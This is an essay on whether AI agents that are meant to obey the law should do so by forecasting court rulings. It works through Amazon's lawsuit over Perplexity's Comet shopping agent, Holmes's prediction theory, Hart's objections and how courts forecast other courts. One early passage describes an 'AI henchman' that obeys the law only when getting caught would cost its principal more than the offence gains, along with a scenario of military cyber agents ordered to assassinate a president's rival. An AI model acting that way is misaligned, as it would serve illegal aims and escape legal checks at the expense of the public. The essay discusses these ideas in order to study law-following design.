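# Predicting court decisions as a morally neutral way to tell AI what the law is

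## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

The predictive approach is a proposed way for AI systems to work out what the law requires when their developers want them to obey it. Lawyers often disagree about this, and an AI that is about to act cannot wait for them to agree. Under the proposal, the AI forecasts how a court would rule on the act and treats the forecast as its answer. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do. Part of its appeal for AI is that neither the system nor the company behind it seems to have to decide what is morally right.

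### A disputed purchase

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is an example of the kind of disagreement at issue. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A user can tell the agent to find a product on Amazon. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the agent takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to transmit the label that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal statute that forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization.

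Suppose that in May 2026 a shopper asks such an agent to log in to her Amazon account and order a kettle. She consents to the agent using her account, but Amazon does not. Should an agent that refuses to break the law place the order?

In the American court system, a trial court hears the evidence, decides the facts and rules first. The losing side can appeal to a higher court, which mostly checks whether the trial judge got the law right. The Supreme Court is above the federal appeals courts. When a higher court rules on a point of law, its ruling is a precedent that the courts below it must follow in later cases of the same kind. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties but no other court.

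As of May, the most recent ruling was a trial judge's decision in Amazon's favour. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* reports that on March 9 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the statute. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 precedent in which the appeals court held that a platform may shut out a third party even when users have willingly given that party their passwords. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make before trial if the claimant looks likely to win. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

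McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled calling her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. Its judges reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, they also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused, and limited their holding to the record in front of them. The limit soon mattered when a federal judge in California trimmed Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026)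 reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

Both sides had the same statute and precedents but disagreed about what the word "access" covers when software acts for a person. Perplexity compared its agent to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers controlled the agent, which made the agent's conduct Perplexity's own. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the Ninth Circuit remarked that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Lawyers call this a hard case, meaning one in which competent people disagree about what the existing law requires.

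### Why give an AI the law and not a morality

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents that do whatever their users ask and leave the legal risk to others would be dangerous in high-stakes settings. It proposes agents that serve their principals (the people or bodies they act for) only within the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal more than the offence would help.

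They worry most about AI henchmen in government. A human official who receives an unlawful order may refuse it out of conscience or fear of prison, and a would-be dictator has to take both into account. An AI henchman has neither motive. In one of their imagined scenarios, a president orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate an election rival. They are less sure when the law should require such a design outside government, and even within government they do not ask for obedience to every rule. They care far more about the core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) than about jaywalking.

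The main alternative to this design is value alignment, in which the developer builds in ethical limits that users cannot override. It is hard to settle whose ethics these should be. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the controversy over Google's Gemini image generator in early 2024. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and it produced racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and declined to draw white couples. Critics took this as proof that the company's politics had influenced its product. Whatever the cause, the episode shows how quickly a company's choice of values can lead to a public dispute.

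On this view, law has a better claim to obedience because it comes from institutions that citizens can vote for and contest. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists this advantage, legitimacy, first and adds three others. Law is authoritative, because lawyers broadly agree that it is found in constitutions, statutes and decided cases. No list of moral principles is nearly as widely recognized. Law is also more precise than most moral injunctions, even when it is poorly drafted. Finally, it is resolvable, because legal systems, unlike ethics, have settled procedures for ending arguments about what a law means.

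These claims are comparative and modest. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, and they do not offer the law as the only limit an AI should have. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues describe alignment to law as a "lower bound" that other safeguards can build on, and they tie its legitimacy to democracies under the rule of law.

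In a hard case, two of the four advantages give little help. Agreement on the sources did not settle whether Comet's agent "accesses" Amazon, and the statute was not precise enough to settle it either. That leaves the procedure for resolving disputes, but the courts are too slow for a shopper's agent that has only seconds to decide. Amazon waited about nine months from its complaint to a ruling on appeal, and that ruling concerned only a temporary order.

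### The choice between judging and forecasting

An agent told to obey the law still has to decide what the law is. It could ask a human lawyer, and O'Keefe and colleagues think it sometimes should. But an agent that consulted one on every legal question would lose much of the efficiency that made it worth using, and people would be tempted to use a less scrupulous agent instead. The agent therefore needs its own method for most decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what that method should be in the fourth question of the research agenda that closes their article, and they consider two candidates.

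One option is for the agent to use its own legal judgment. It would read the statute and the cases, weigh the arguments as a conscientious judge might, and act on its conclusion. The objection is that its conclusions might be "radically unorthodox", and that an agent ready to act on them could unsettle the legal order. Wide use makes this worse. Courts can ignore a professor's article proposing an eccentric theory of computer access, but a widely used agent with the same theory would apply it in every transaction before any judge had considered it. The agent would also be hard to supervise, because someone would have to tell whether it had honestly attempted a reasonable reading or rationalised what its principal wanted. And in some cases the legal materials may not determine a right answer.

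Relying on the agent's judgment would also require its developer to choose a theory of interpretation, which Kolt and colleagues list among the design decisions that alignment to law requires. A textualist judge follows a statute's words, while a purposivist considers what the statute was for, and the two can reach opposite results from the same sentence. A company that trained its agent to be a textualist would be taking a side in a dispute that divides judges.

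The other candidate is the predictive approach, in which the agent follows its forecast of how a court would likely decide. O'Keefe and colleagues call this the more intuitively appealing option. It ties the agent's view of the law to people who already have the authority to interpret it. Courts can also give an answer where the law is controversial or even indeterminate, so the agent can still forecast one when legal reasoning alone does not settle the question. American lawyers also widely accept that it is the role of judges to say what the law is, a principle the Supreme Court laid down in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. Some scholars, known as departmentalists, deny that the judges' reading is supreme over that of the other branches of government.

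O'Keefe and colleagues raise this approach as a research question without recommending it. They recognize that it will struggle with legal rules that never come before a court. They also separate it from the philosophical theory behind it. Holmes's view has many critics as an account of what law is, but the proposal for AI needs only the weaker claim that a person or machine that does not know what the law requires might still do well to act on a forecast of court decisions.

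Others working on law-following AI have taken up the idea. More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met in Cambridge in August 2025, and the Lawfare proceedings of that meeting call the prediction of judgments "one crucial task" for such systems. The proceedings add that a legal system also depends on explanations. A person who loses a case is owed reasons, which a forecast alone does not provide. The proceedings collect themes from the discussion and do not claim a consensus, so they are evidence that the field takes forecasting seriously, but not that it works.

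### Why a forecast looks neutral

A court ruling is an observable fact. People who disagree about whether the Ninth Circuit should have lifted the injunction on August 4 still agree that it did. Nobody can check in the same way whether it is fair for a shopper to send software into Amazon's store when Amazon has forbidden it. To judge that, an agent would have to weigh the shopper's convenience against Amazon's control of its property, and someone would have to tell it how much each counts. To predict what the Ninth Circuit would hold, the agent needs evidence about the court. If the court then rules, the prediction will be right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of the ruling.

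The developer, too, seems to avoid having to decide which school of interpretation is correct. If the judges on the relevant court are mostly textualists, a good forecast will reflect their textualism, and it will change when they do.

Predicting court decisions also appears to let an AI agent avoid an old argument about the nature of law. Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and that a rule can be law whatever its merit. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that finding the law in a hard case takes moral judgment, because principles such as justice and fairness are part of what a judge must apply. A court will rule one way or the other whichever view is right, and the agent's task is to predict that ruling.

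### What a forecast has to specify

"How would a court rule?" is too loose a question for a machine to answer. A usable version has six parts.

| Part | What it fixes | The shopper's kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The conduct in question, and whose conduct it is | Logging in to a customer's Amazon account and placing an order |
| Facts | The circumstances that the court would have before it | The user agrees, Amazon has objected, and the agent works through a browser on the user's own computer |
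| Court | The judges whose ruling counts | The trial court, the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court |
| Date | The moment at which the court would rule | May 2026, or some time after August 4 |
| Probability of illegality | The chance, from 0 to 1, that this court would hold the act unlawful | The agent's estimate |
| Decision | What the agent does with that number | Place the order, refuse, or ask someone |

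The first four parts define the question and the fifth is the answer:

p = P(court C would hold act A unlawful, given facts F, at date t)

The agent then turns p into a decision, for instance by refusing whenever p exceeds some fixed level.

The Amazon case shows how much p can change while the agent's task stays the same. If C is the trial judge and t is the spring of 2026, p is high, because she had just ruled. If C is the Ninth Circuit and t is after August 4, p is low, at least for a browser on a laptop. Switching from a laptop to a phone changes F, and the litigation over phones continues. The word "hold" also needs care, because both rulings concerned a preliminary injunction. Each court was itself estimating whether Amazon would win in the end, so an agent that treated either ruling as a final verdict would have misread it.

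Whose conduct counts is equally unclear. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the statute contemplates access by a person and that the agent is "a tool, not a person". But one version of alignment to law that Kolt and colleagues describe would have an AI follow the rules that would bind it if it were human, whether or not those rules actually apply to it. If a human assistant employed by Perplexity had logged in to Amazon in the agent's place, after Amazon had told the company to stay out, the 2016 precedent might well lead to the opposite result. The agent would then have two defensible forecasts about the same kettle, and no court ruling could settle which one it should act on.

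## The prediction theory of law, from Holmes to Hart

The predictive approach takes its central idea from an 1897 lecture on how to study law by Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. American lawyers built on the lecture in the 1920s and 1930s, and in 1961 the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart published objections that most philosophers of law still find convincing. How much these objections should worry someone designing an AI depends on what kind of claim Holmes was making.

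### Holmes and the bad man

Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* that people pay lawyers because judges can, in certain cases, call on the whole power of the state, and people want to know when they risk having that power used against them. Lawyers work this out from past cases, treatises and statutes. Holmes therefore described the object of legal study as prediction, and he valued general rules because they make predictions easier to remember. If a client was wearing a white hat when he signed a contract, his lawyer leaves out the hat because it will not affect what the court does.

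Holmes also defined a legal duty as a prediction that if a man does or omits certain things, a court will make him suffer for it. He thought lawyers had the order backwards when they treated the duty as existing first and acquiring a penalty afterwards. He defined law itself as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious", whereas some textbooks called it a system of reason or a deduction from ethics.

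Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, in order to keep it apart from morals. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He therefore has as much reason as a good man to learn what the courts will do, but he doesn't care whether their rulings follow from sound principles.

From the bad man's point of view, some familiar legal distinctions matter less. He pays the same amount whether an act is fined or taxed. If he takes property, he must pay its value whether he took it wrongfully or under a statute that permits it. Even the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that whoever breaks it will have to pay damages. Holmes made an exception for injunctions, where he agreed that it made sense to speak of a duty because a court can jail a defendant who disobeys. He thought such cases too few to support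 a general theory. The order that Amazon won against Perplexity in March 2026 was an injunction, so it falls within his exception.

Holmes's larger complaint was that lawyers kept confusing the legal and moral meanings of words such as "duty", "malice" and "negligence". He told of a parson, three centuries earlier, who preached that a man had helped to torture a saint and had died in torment for it. The man was alive, happened to hear the sermon, and sued. The judge told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had spoken innocently, without malice. By Holmes's day, "malicious" had a technical meaning, and lawyers applied it to a false statement that was plainly likely to do harm, whatever the speaker's motives.

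Holmes still thought morality important. He called the law the "witness and external deposit of our moral life" and said that he was setting wider concerns aside only to learn the law. He also denied that logic alone produces rulings. He thought that a judgment about the relative worth of competing interests, often an unconscious one, lay behind an opinion's logical form. Forecasting rulings therefore requires studying judges' values as well as the rules.

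### What the realists added

The legal realists were a loose movement of lawyers, strongest in the 1920s and 1930s, who explained rulings by what judges do and not by written rules alone. Karl Llewellyn stated the view most bluntly in *The Bramble Bush* (1930), a set of lectures for new law students at Columbia. He told them that the law is what officials, including sheriffs, clerks and jailers, do about disputes. In his view, rules mattered so far as they helped a student predict what judges would do, and were otherwise "pretty playthings", a phrase Hart quotes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter seven of *The Concept of Law*.

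Llewellyn retreated in the 1951 edition. He called his words about officials unhappy and at best a partial statement of the truth, because one job of law is to control and guide officials. This is a large concession, since a rule that only predicts what a sheriff will do gives the sheriff no guidance.

Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, applied the theory to individual decisions. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), he held that the law on a particular set of facts is a court's decision about those facts. Before the decision, there is only a lawyer's guess. On this view, an AI agent asked to buy a kettle could not look up the law on that purchase, because no court would have ruled on it. Frank also thought the guesses were often poor because decisions depended so much on the judge's personality.

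Felix Cohen, a lawyer in the federal government, was more hopeful about finding patterns. His article "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935) mocked courts for treating practical questions as metaphysical ones. New York's highest court had asked where a Pennsylvania coal company "was" to decide whether someone could sue it in New York. Cohen objected that nobody has ever seen a corporation. He wanted lawyers to ask how courts actually decide such cases and how they ought to, and to look for social causes of decisions as well as the quirks of individual judges.

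The Danish philosopher Alf Ross developed a more careful version, which appeared in English in 1958 as *On Law and Justice*. For Ross, calling a rule valid Danish law means that Danish courts will probably apply it in future cases, because the judges experience it as binding. He compared this to watching chess, where a spectator who sees only pieces moving will not understand the game until he knows which rules the players accept. Ross therefore treated the judges' attitude to the rules as part of the evidence for the forecast.

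Green (2011), in *Leiter on the Legal Realists*, distinguishes a prediction theory that reduces law to concrete judgments from one that reduces it to regularities in how judges and other officials behave. Frank's view fits the first, while Ross's is closer to the second. A regularity can exist before anyone has filed a lawsuit, so Ross can say there is already law on a question where Frank would say we can only guess.

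### A definition, advice or a research method

As a theory of what law is, the claim is that legal duties are only predictions of official behaviour, which has to hold for every legal statement, including a judge's. As advice to lawyers, it is more modest. A client who asks about the law usually wants to know what will happen to him, so his lawyer should tell him that. As a research method, it means that scholars should explain and forecast decisions by looking at what courts do, without having to commit to any definition of law.

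Holmes's lecture gives some support both to reading the prediction theory as a definition of law and to reading it as a method of study. His remark about prophecies sounds like a definition, but he was addressing people who wanted to use the law as "the instrument of their business", and he presented the bad man as a device for studying it. Later readers have divided along these lines. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture for the centenary, lists the prediction theory and the bad man among four linked ideas that make up a "Holmesian positivism". Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that reading Hart, Frank or Cohen into the lecture distorts much of it. Luban thinks Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions.

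Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor who disagreed with Hart about law and morality, was impatient with all such definitions. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) called them "definitional fiats", including both the prediction of state force and the command of a sovereign, and wanted to know what purpose they served. A lawyer advising a client or a scholar studying courts can easily say what purpose the prediction theory serves, but Hart's objections explain why that is harder for someone who offers it as the truth about law.

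### A judge does not predict herself

Hart admired Holmes and shared his wish to keep law and morals apart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) wrote that Holmes was sometimes clearly wrong, but that even then he always expressed his views clearly. Hart's main criticism came in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, treats the slogans of Holmes and Llewellyn as "great exaggerations" of truths that other theorists had neglected.

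One objection is that the prediction theory plainly misdescribes the question a judge asks when deciding a case. Suppose a supreme court judge asks herself whether a statute forbids what the defendant did. If the law is a prediction of what her court will decide, she is asking what she and her colleagues are about to do, and whatever they do will prove the prediction right. Hart, in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, observed that when a judge declares a rule valid she is giving part of the reason for her decision. She is using the rule as a guide, whereas a spectator might treat it as a sign of what she will do. Finnis, another legal philosopher, presents this point as Hart's answer to the realists who reduce law to prediction.

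The objection succeeds against the prediction theory as a definition of law, because a definition has to cover judges as well as the people who appear before them. Even if a trial judge can sensibly forecast what the appeals court will do, the appeals judges still need something to decide by.

The objection does not apply to advice to lawyers. Hart conceded that whatever truth the prediction theory has applies to private individuals and their advisers, the people Holmes had in mind. Cohen drew a similar distinction in 1935, writing that a lawyer who asks whether there is a contract wants to know what a court will do, while a judge who asks this wants to know whether she should impose liability. The objection does not apply to research either. Ross assigned the predictions to scholars who describe the law and treated judges' own pronouncements as directives.

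### Rules are reasons as well as signs

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagines someone who watches a busy street and notes that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. This observer can predict the traffic well, but he treats a red light only as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a reason to stop and a ground for criticising anyone who does not. The observer has only an external point of view, while the drivers have what Hart calls the internal point of view, that of people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for judging other people's.

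Hart objects that the prediction theory, by its definition of law, excludes the internal point of view. Breaking a legal rule makes punishment likely, but it also justifies the punishment, and a prediction leaves out that justification.

He also tests the theory with a simpler case, that of a man who has a duty to report for military service but has left the country or bribed the court, so there is no chance that anyone will punish him. If a duty were a prediction of punishment, saying that he still has one would be a contradiction, yet people say such things all the time and understand each other.

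A defender of Holmes can fix part of this by predicting what a court would hold if the man were standing before it, so that his flight abroad no longer matters. The AI's forecast already has this conditional form. The bribed court is a harder case, because it really would let him off. The defender has to exclude bribery from the forecast, and that exclusion is hard to justify without some idea of what a court is supposed to base its decision on.

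The objection has little force for a lawyer whose client is a bad man. Hart concedes that the external point of view very nearly describes how rules work in the lives of people who reject them and fear only the consequences. But many clients are not like that, and elsewhere in the book Hart asks why the law should be more concerned with the bad man than with a "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what it is. A law-following AI resembles the puzzled man. Its designers want it to comply even when nobody would catch it breaking the law, so the chance of a penalty is the wrong thing for it to predict.

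Researchers can accept the objection and still predict rulings if they treat the rules judges accept as evidence of how they will rule. Hart compared many forecasts of rulings to the forecast that chess players will move the bishop diagonally, which is reliable because the players accept a rule about bishops. Ross had already recognized this, which is why his version of the prediction theory comes closest to withstanding the objection.

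Hart still thought that Ross's kind of theory left out the difference between having an obligation and feeling one. An observer may be able to predict when judges will feel bound, but a person can have an obligation without feeling it. A hardened swindler who runs off without paying the rent had an obligation to pay it, even if he never felt any pressure to do so.

### The scorer who gets it wrong

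Within the legal system, only a legislature can overrule a supreme court. This counts in favour of the realists' view that the law is whatever the court says it is. Hart used a story about a game to answer that view.

Players can keep score themselves, each applying the scoring rule as honestly as he can. If they appoint an official scorer and make his rulings final, a run he records counts even if he was drunk or made an honest mistake and the batsman never moved. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. A player who insists that there was no run is applying that rule without official authority. It would be absurd to say that he tried to predict the scorer's ruling and failed.

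Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. The players could only predict the scorer's rulings, and it would be meaningless to call the scorer wrong. He thought that real courts are like the ordinary scorer. They have much more room for choice than a scorer does, and their rulings become precedents. But legal rules have a core of settled meaning that judges are not free to ignore, so a final ruling can be mistaken.

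Hart stated the best reply to this himself. Once a supreme tribunal has ruled, the statement that it was wrong "has no consequences within the system", and a defendant who has to pay the judgment may see little point in calling it an error. Still, people distinguish the ruling from the law. The critic who called Judge Chesney's March decision for Amazon a shockingly poor effort was complaining about how she had applied the statute. His complaint would have made just as much sense if every higher court had agreed with her. But if the law is just what courts will do, the complaint would then have been only a bad forecast.

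The scorer example therefore counts heavily against the prediction theory as a definition. A lawyer whose client wants only to avoid liability can ignore this objection, because he should forecast the court's mistakes too. If the client wants to obey the law, the lawyer may have to tell him that the likely ruling differs from the best reading of the statute. Researchers need the idea of a mistaken ruling to study how often courts get the law wrong, but not to forecast outcomes.

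*Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart never denied that judges have discretion, only that it turns adjudication into a game of scorer's discretion. He also set a limit to the comparison. A few bad rulings leave the game as it was, but if they become frequent, or the scorer repudiates the scoring rule, the players are playing a different game.

### Who counts as a court

Hart's last and most basic objection is that predicting what courts will do presupposes that there are courts. Rules make the woman in the robe a judge, and her statement a ruling instead of a private opinion, by giving her the power to decide cases. Hart calls these rules of adjudication and groups them among the secondary rules, which are rules about other rules. A community that understood decisions and predictions of decisions but had no notion of a rule could not tell a court from anyone else. Hart concludes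 that denying all rules while talking of courts is "quite incoherent".

A more cautious theorist can accept that the rules setting up courts are not predictions and still say that all other rules are. Hart thought this theorist would have to exempt more than that, because the realists called statutes sources of law, and a statute can be a source only if some rule gives the legislature power to make it. But he also conceded that the realists may never have meant to deny rules of this kind. Their examples came mostly from rules that impose duties on private people or give them rights. So the objection refutes the sweeping version of the theory but only weakens the narrower one.

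Lawyers and researchers need to know which bodies are courts before they can forecast what courts will decide, so they can't learn this by forecasting. This causes them little trouble in a stable country, where everyone agrees on which bodies are courts and they can take the answer from the existing legal system.

### Leiter's defence of the realists

Hart thought that rule-scepticism deserved serious attention only as a theory of how judges decide, which claims that they follow hunches and then pick rules to make the result look justified. He granted that some decisions may be made this way. But people can follow rules without reciting them, as a chess player does when he makes a move and would cite the rules only if someone challenged it. Hart also denied that unforeseen exceptions leave judges free to do as they please, because "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule."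 A promise to visit a friend is still a promise, even though it gives way if someone falls dangerously ill.

Brian Leiter, an American philosopher of law, argues that the legal realists wanted to explain what causes judges to decide as they do, in the manner of an empirical science, and did not offer a rival definition of law. To claim that legal rules leave cases open, they also needed an account of which rules are legal, and Leiter thinks they took it from positivism without saying so. If he is right, Hart's objections about judges, reasons and courts were aimed at a theory the realists did not hold.

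Leiter's defence of the realists gives up their most famous claim. Green's *Legal Realism as Theory* notes that even Leiter has nothing good to say about a prediction theory of law, and that he defends the realists partly by denying that they meant to offer one. Llewellyn's sentence about officials is hard to reconcile with that denial. Green thinks the realists did advocate a prediction theory, the one about regularities, and that this indirectly supports Leiter's picture of them as forerunners of a scientific jurisprudence.

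Dagan (2024), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, rejects more of Leiter's account. He argues that the realists thought formal legal sources leave more undecided than Leiter says, and that Leiter misses their distinction between those sources and law itself. He also denies that realism was only a description of how judges decide. Leiter (2020), in *What Is a Realist Theory of Law?*, sets out a realist theory of his own, which he does not present as an account of what earlier realists believed.

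On Leiter's reading, the remaining disagreement between Hart and the realists is about how much of the law is indeterminate. Hart thought it was indeterminate only at the margins, while the realists saw much more indeterminacy, at least in the disputes that reach appeal courts. Evidence about actual decisions can help settle this question, which bears directly on how an AI should predict them. If Hart is right, knowing the rules should be enough to predict most rulings. The more the realists are right, the more the AI needs to know about the judges.

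### A false theory and a usable method

O'Keefe and colleagues reply to Holmes's critics that even a false theory of law may guide action when the law is uncertain. Hart had made nearly the same point, writing that when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, often the most anyone can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do".

The objection about the judge does not apply to this reply, because an agent buying a kettle is like a private person taking advice and is not deciding anyone's case. The objection would apply if a court adopted the agent's forecasts as its own reasons.

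To meet the objection about what makes a court a court, the developer has to tell the agent which courts count, using a source other than the forecast. This is easy in most countries at most times.

The predictive approach only partly answers Hart's point about reasons. It avoids the philosophical error, because the agent can act on a forecast without believing that legal duties are forecasts. But Hart also showed that good forecasts rest largely on knowing which rules judges accept and what those rules require. An agent that predicts courts well will therefore still have to do a good deal of ordinary legal reasoning. The purpose of that reasoning changes, since the agent is working out what the judges will find persuasive rather than what it finds persuasive itself.

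The scorer example still applies in full. An agent that acts on its forecast of a court's decision will do so even when it foresees that the court will get the law wrong. That would make sense for a bad man, who wants to know what will happen to him. But a law-following AI is supposed to obey the law, which in such a case differs from the forecast.

O'Keefe and colleagues' phrase "under legal uncertainty" suggests a way to limit the damage. The agent could apply a rule directly where its meaning is plain and forecast court decisions only where competent lawyers disagree. It would then follow a clear statute even if a court was about to misread it. It would still rely on forecasts in hard cases, where it is much less obvious that a court's answer could be a mistake. But the agent would have to tell plain cases from hard ones before forecasting, and lawyers sometimes disagree about which cases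 are plain.

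## Which court, which facts and which influences the forecast may count

Even after an agent recognises a hard case, it cannot forecast the decision until its developer has specified the court, the date and the facts. The developer must also decide whether the forecast may count non-legal pressures. American judges and tax lawyers already make legal forecasts under restrictions, so developers can take some tested answers from their practice.

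### One act, two courts

Suppose an agent thinks that a trial court would find an act unlawful with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the losing side always appeals, and that the appeals court reverses 30% of findings that the act was unlawful and 10% of findings that it was lawful. The act can then end up unlawful in two ways: the trial court condemns it and the appeals court agrees, or the trial court clears it and the appeals court reverses. The total probability is

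(0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46

An agent that refuses whenever illegality is more likely than not would refuse if it forecast the trial court's decision but go ahead if it forecast the appeals court's. With these reversal rates, the two forecasts lead to opposite choices whenever the probability that the trial court finds the act illegal is between 0.5 and about 0.67. Many hard cases probably fall in that range.

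The calculation assumes that everybody appeals. If only defendants could afford to, the figure would drop to 0.42, and if only claimants could, it would rise to 0.64. A forecast of how a lawsuit would end is therefore partly a forecast of who can pay for lawyers. The developer can avoid this by asking what the appeals court would hold if the question came before it, whether or not anyone would appeal.

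Courts at different levels sometimes disagree much more sharply. A federal statute let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. President Trump removed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a trial court ordered her reinstatement, and the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the order because the government had "no likelihood of success" against a directly applicable precedent. The Supreme Court suspended the order, took the case, and on June 29, 2026 overruled the 1935 decision 6–3. While the case was pending, an agent asked to help carry out the removal would have put the chance that it was illegal near 1 if it forecast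 the appeals court's ruling, and probably below a half if it forecast the Supreme Court's.

Federal judges have to choose a court to forecast whenever they apply state law. They hear many disputes between people from different states, and since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) they have had to decide them under the state's own law, including law made by its courts. If the state's highest court has not settled the point, the federal judge makes an *Erie* guess, a prediction of how that court would rule. Clerkin (2021) notes that this often means applying a recent opinion of that court. If there is none, the next best evidence is the decisions of the state's intermediate appeals courts. In 1940 the Supreme Court reversed a federal appeals court for departing from the opinion of a much lower court in New Jersey, but today federal judges treat lower-court decisions as evidence of how the highest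 court would rule.

The highest court makes the final decision on what the state's law is, and its answer does not depend on which trial judge hears the case. If six of the ten trial judges in a district would condemn an act and four would clear it, an agent that forecasts the trial court's ruling would put the probability of condemnation at 0.6, then change it to 0 or 1 when the court assigns a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge's ruling could change how every law-following AI reads the law, which would magnify that judge's eccentricities even if she acted in good faith. They suggest sending disputes about the law for such systems to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country. But a supreme court decides few cases, so an agent forecasting its rulings would often have little direct evidence about something as ordinary as an online purchase.

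An agent that works nationwide also has to deal with appeals courts that disagree with each other. An older tax regulation, *26 CFR 1.6661-3*, had a rule for this. Whether a taxpayer had "substantial authority" for a position did not depend on where he lived, so an unfavourable ruling from his own region counted no more than one from elsewhere. But a controlling precedent in his favour from the appeals court that would hear his case was enough by itself. This rule suited a penalty that the government wanted to reserve for weak positions. A developer who wanted a cautious agent might well reverse it and let an unfavourable local precedent settle the matter.

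### Precedents that are about to fall

Forecasters mostly ignore possible new statutes and use the law already in force. Taxpayers sometimes try to escape certain penalties by saying that they reasonably believed their treatment of an item was correct. A provision of the US tax code, reproduced by OpenJurist, requires that belief to rest on the law that existed when they filed the return. An international accounting standard for uncertain taxes has a similar cutoff. The XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, explains that companies measure tax under laws already enacted or "substantively enacted", which includes a bill only when its passage is practically complete.

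Changes made by judges are harder to leave out of the forecast, because courts usually apply a new ruling to people who acted before it. The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) explained in *Agostini v. Felton* that this is its general practice even when it overrules a precedent. A court may therefore judge someone who relies on a precedent today by the ruling that later replaces it, so Holmes's bad man would want a forecast of that later ruling.

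Federal judges making an *Erie* guess can look ahead in this way. Stephen Sachs, a Harvard law professor, explained why in a February 2025 talk, recorded in Catholic University's *Erie and the Nature of Law transcript*. The aim is for a litigant to get the same answer in federal court as in state court. A state trial judge may have to follow a 120-year-old precedent, but the loser can appeal to the state's supreme court, which can discard it. A federal case will not reach that court unless the federal judges formally refer the question, so they have to imagine that appeal.

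For federal law, the Supreme Court insists on the opposite. Lower courts must follow a precedent that directly controls a case and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court. In 1985 the Court ruled that New York City could not send public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. By the 1990s, later decisions had undercut the ruling's reasoning, and the city asked a trial court to lift the order enforcing it. The trial court refused. In *Agostini*, the Supreme Court overruled its 1985 decision and reversed the judgment below, but said the trial court had been correct to refuse. The trial judge had to rule against the city even though an accurate forecast would have been that the city would eventually win.

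The two rules are consistent because the options for appeal differ. If a trial judge applies a federal precedent that is likely to be overruled, the loser can still ask the Supreme Court to overrule it, but if a federal judge does the same with state law, the loser may have no such appeal. An AI agent is partly like both judges. Its refusal to place an order produces no judgment to appeal, which is a reason to anticipate the overruling. But it has even less authority than a trial judge to disregard a precedent that has not yet been overruled.

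Lawyers argued over this rule before *Agostini*, because the Supreme Court had already announced it in 1989. Evan Caminker, in *Precedent and Prediction* (1994), and Michael Dorf, in an article published early in 1995, both asked when a lower court should try to predict a higher one. Caminker thought the rule justified while Dorf himself did not, as Dorf recalled in *Child porn, 6th Amendment and Anticipatory Overrulings* (Dorf on Law, 2008). Dorf would let a lower court conclude that newer decisions have changed the law if it relied on reasons the Supreme Court itself might give, but not if it counted the votes of individual Justices. He added in 2008 that the Supreme Court was hearing fewer cases, so lower courts were giving the final answer to more litigants, who deserved those courts' best understanding of the law instead of an outdated rule.

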